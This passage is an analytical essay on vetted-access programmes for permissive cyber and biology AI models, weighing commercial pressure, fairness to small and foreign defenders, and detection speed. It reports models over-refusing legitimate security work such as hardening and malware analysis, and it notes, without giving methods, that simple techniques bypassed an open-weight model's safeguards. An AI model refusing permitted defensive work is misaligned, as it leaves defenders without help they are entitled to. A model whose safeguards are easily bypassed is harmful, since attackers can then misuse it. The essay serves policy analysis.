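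Commercial pressure is harder to dismiss. When OpenAI began its cyber programme in February 2026, only invited users could use its more permissive models. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a newer cyber model. Soni and Singh report fears that American safeguards could send customers to Chinese rivals, and a company worried about losing customers has a reason to approve borderline applicants.

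The growth doesn't prove that commercial pressure lowered the standards. OpenAI said from the start that it wanted to put its tools in defenders' hands quickly, before other capable models spread. Rival models also improved during those months, which made tight restrictions less useful. The 2026 dispute over data retention is clearer evidence of commercial pressure, because after customers objected, Anthropic relaxed a safeguard it had called essential. Commercial pressure would also be a more likely explanation if providers loosened access in fields where open-weight models had not caught up.

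### Small and foreign teams

The people with the least access are often those who need it most. Hugging Face could switch models during an incident because hosting open-weight models is its business. Cisco Talos thinks most organisations couldn't do the same. Commercial models could refuse requests from a small hospital or charity, which might have neither the computers to run its own model nor the staff to apply for vetted access. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued after the attack that all defenders, not just a chosen few, need powerful, unrestricted models.

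OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. In April it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear criteria and automated checks. Automated checks let in more small teams, but they are easier to pass. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that users could get the programme's entry-level access by submitting a photo of a government ID. A provider that wants to be fair to unknown applicants has to accept weaker evidence about them, so it should give them less dangerous access. Anthropic does this by limiting individuals to its lowest tier, but that tier doesn't cover the penetration testing that many freelancers do for a living.

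Foreign defenders also face the risk that a government will cut them off. In June, a US order directed at foreign nationals led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. Executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos were among those who asked the Trump administration to reverse its restrictions, arguing that they hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the move set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. Anthropic later restored the model, but a foreign bank that had built its defences around it would have reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup.

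### Reserving the strongest biology tools for trusted researchers

Some biosecurity experts want vetting to determine who can use a model at all, not only who gets reduced filtering. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biological threats, wants only responsible researchers to have access to the most powerful biological AI models, including specialised models that design proteins.

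NTI's approach depends on vetting even more than the cyber programmes do, because wrongly rejecting or approving an applicant does more harm. A security researcher whom OpenAI turns down can still use its general model with the ordinary safeguards, but a biologist turned down under NTI's approach would get no access to the most powerful tools. A malicious applicant who was wrongly approved would get a capability that the public doesn't have at all.

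Supporters have proposed ways to strengthen the vetting. Carter and Butchello propose tiers of access, with checks that depend partly on how risky the tool is, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a summary of their report. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) would have research institutions vouch for their own staff, monitor what users do and what the tools produce, and impose consequences for misuse and negligent supervision. This would give a university a reason to watch its laboratories, but it would not help if the institution itself were behind the misuse.

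These controls also work only where someone can enforce them. *Know Your Scientist* notes that researchers use many protein-design tools through APIs, which a provider can restrict. Once a tool's weights are public, nobody can require its users to apply for access.

Fairness may matter even more in biology, because outbreaks often begin far from the institutions that vetters know best. In March 2026, CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, held a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's Africa office on AI tools for pandemic preparedness. Participants wanted decisions about trusted users to consider local context and equal access, with representative and transparent oversight. Otherwise, a drug company with better documentation might get access while an African laboratory studying a new virus does not.

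### What the two sides disagree about

A rough formula shows how the main disagreements fit together:

added harm = abused accounts × days until discovery × share of the capability that attackers can't get elsewhere

Suppose attackers abuse ten exempt accounts for 30 days each. If they could get no similar help elsewhere, that adds 300 account-days of risk. The added risk would be 30 account-days if an open-weight model already gave them 90% of the same help, or if the provider discovered each abuse after three days. Fast detection can therefore offset the extra risk from a model that is more capable than open-weight ones. The value of exemptions depends mostly on how often filters block honest work.

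#### How common false refusals are

Campbell and colleagues found that three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the competition requests, with rates ranging from 6.6% for Meta's Llama to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. The study identified refusals by looking for typical phrases and counted vague answers as refusals.

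Those numbers may not apply to today's models, which often have separate cyber classifiers. The models in the competition refused no requests to analyse logs, yet Hugging Face was blocked when it tried to do that in 2026. Refusal is almost total for advanced offensive work, as OpenAI's test of its general model showed. How much refusals hinder security teams overall therefore depends on how much of their work is advanced or involves real attack material. Cisco Talos advises security teams to record their own refusal rates. If vetted customers published their rates from before and after approval, outsiders could see how much exemptions help.

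#### What open-weight models already give attackers

Four evaluations compare open-weight models' hacking ability with that of closed ones:

| Evaluation | Open-weight model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Matches closed models released 4 months earlier |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Matches a closed model released almost 7 months earlier |
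| UK AISI and CAISI, simulated company network | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Completes 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best US models |
| Barry, combined cyber index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Matches the best closed models of 6–7 months earlier |

The first two results come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025. The others come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI.

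Open-weight models are already dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker, but the government institutes also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did little to stop offensive work.

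A model released a few months later can still be far more capable. On December 1, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and GLM-5.3 would probably fail too if Barry's estimate is right. An exempt account on the newest models is therefore much more useful to an attacker than one on a model from early 2026, and providers could reasonably relax their vetting as each model ages.

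The months of delay also have value. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

It is less clear how much damage comparable models do once anyone can download them. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April, since GLM-5.3 had caused little visible harm. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, so a rise in disclosures could mean defenders are doing their job.

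There is less evidence for biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks and was only a few months behind leading US models. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable US models. This weakens the case for strict biology filters, but a model that answers these questions may still not give a novice enough help to make a weapon. A released pathogen also can't be recalled, unlike a software flaw, which developers can patch.

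#### How quickly a provider would notice abuse

How quickly a provider must detect misuse depends on the field. A provider that takes two weeks to notice a misused account might still interrupt a novice's biological weapons project, which Anthropic expects to take weeks or months. But it would notice an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took a weekend, only after it had ended. Cyber exemptions therefore need automatic monitoring that detects misuse within hours, as well as periodic review.

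The known cases of stolen keys, in which attackers kept going for weeks, support the critics' case. But those thieves were probably using ordinary accounts, and a provider may watch exempt ones more closely. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its permissive models for customers who have zero data retention or who reach the models through other companies' platforms, because it sees less of what they do. This suggests that OpenAI also thinks being able to see how customers use the models is important to whether an exemption is safe. The most useful evidence would be published data on how quickly providers detect misuse of exempt accounts.
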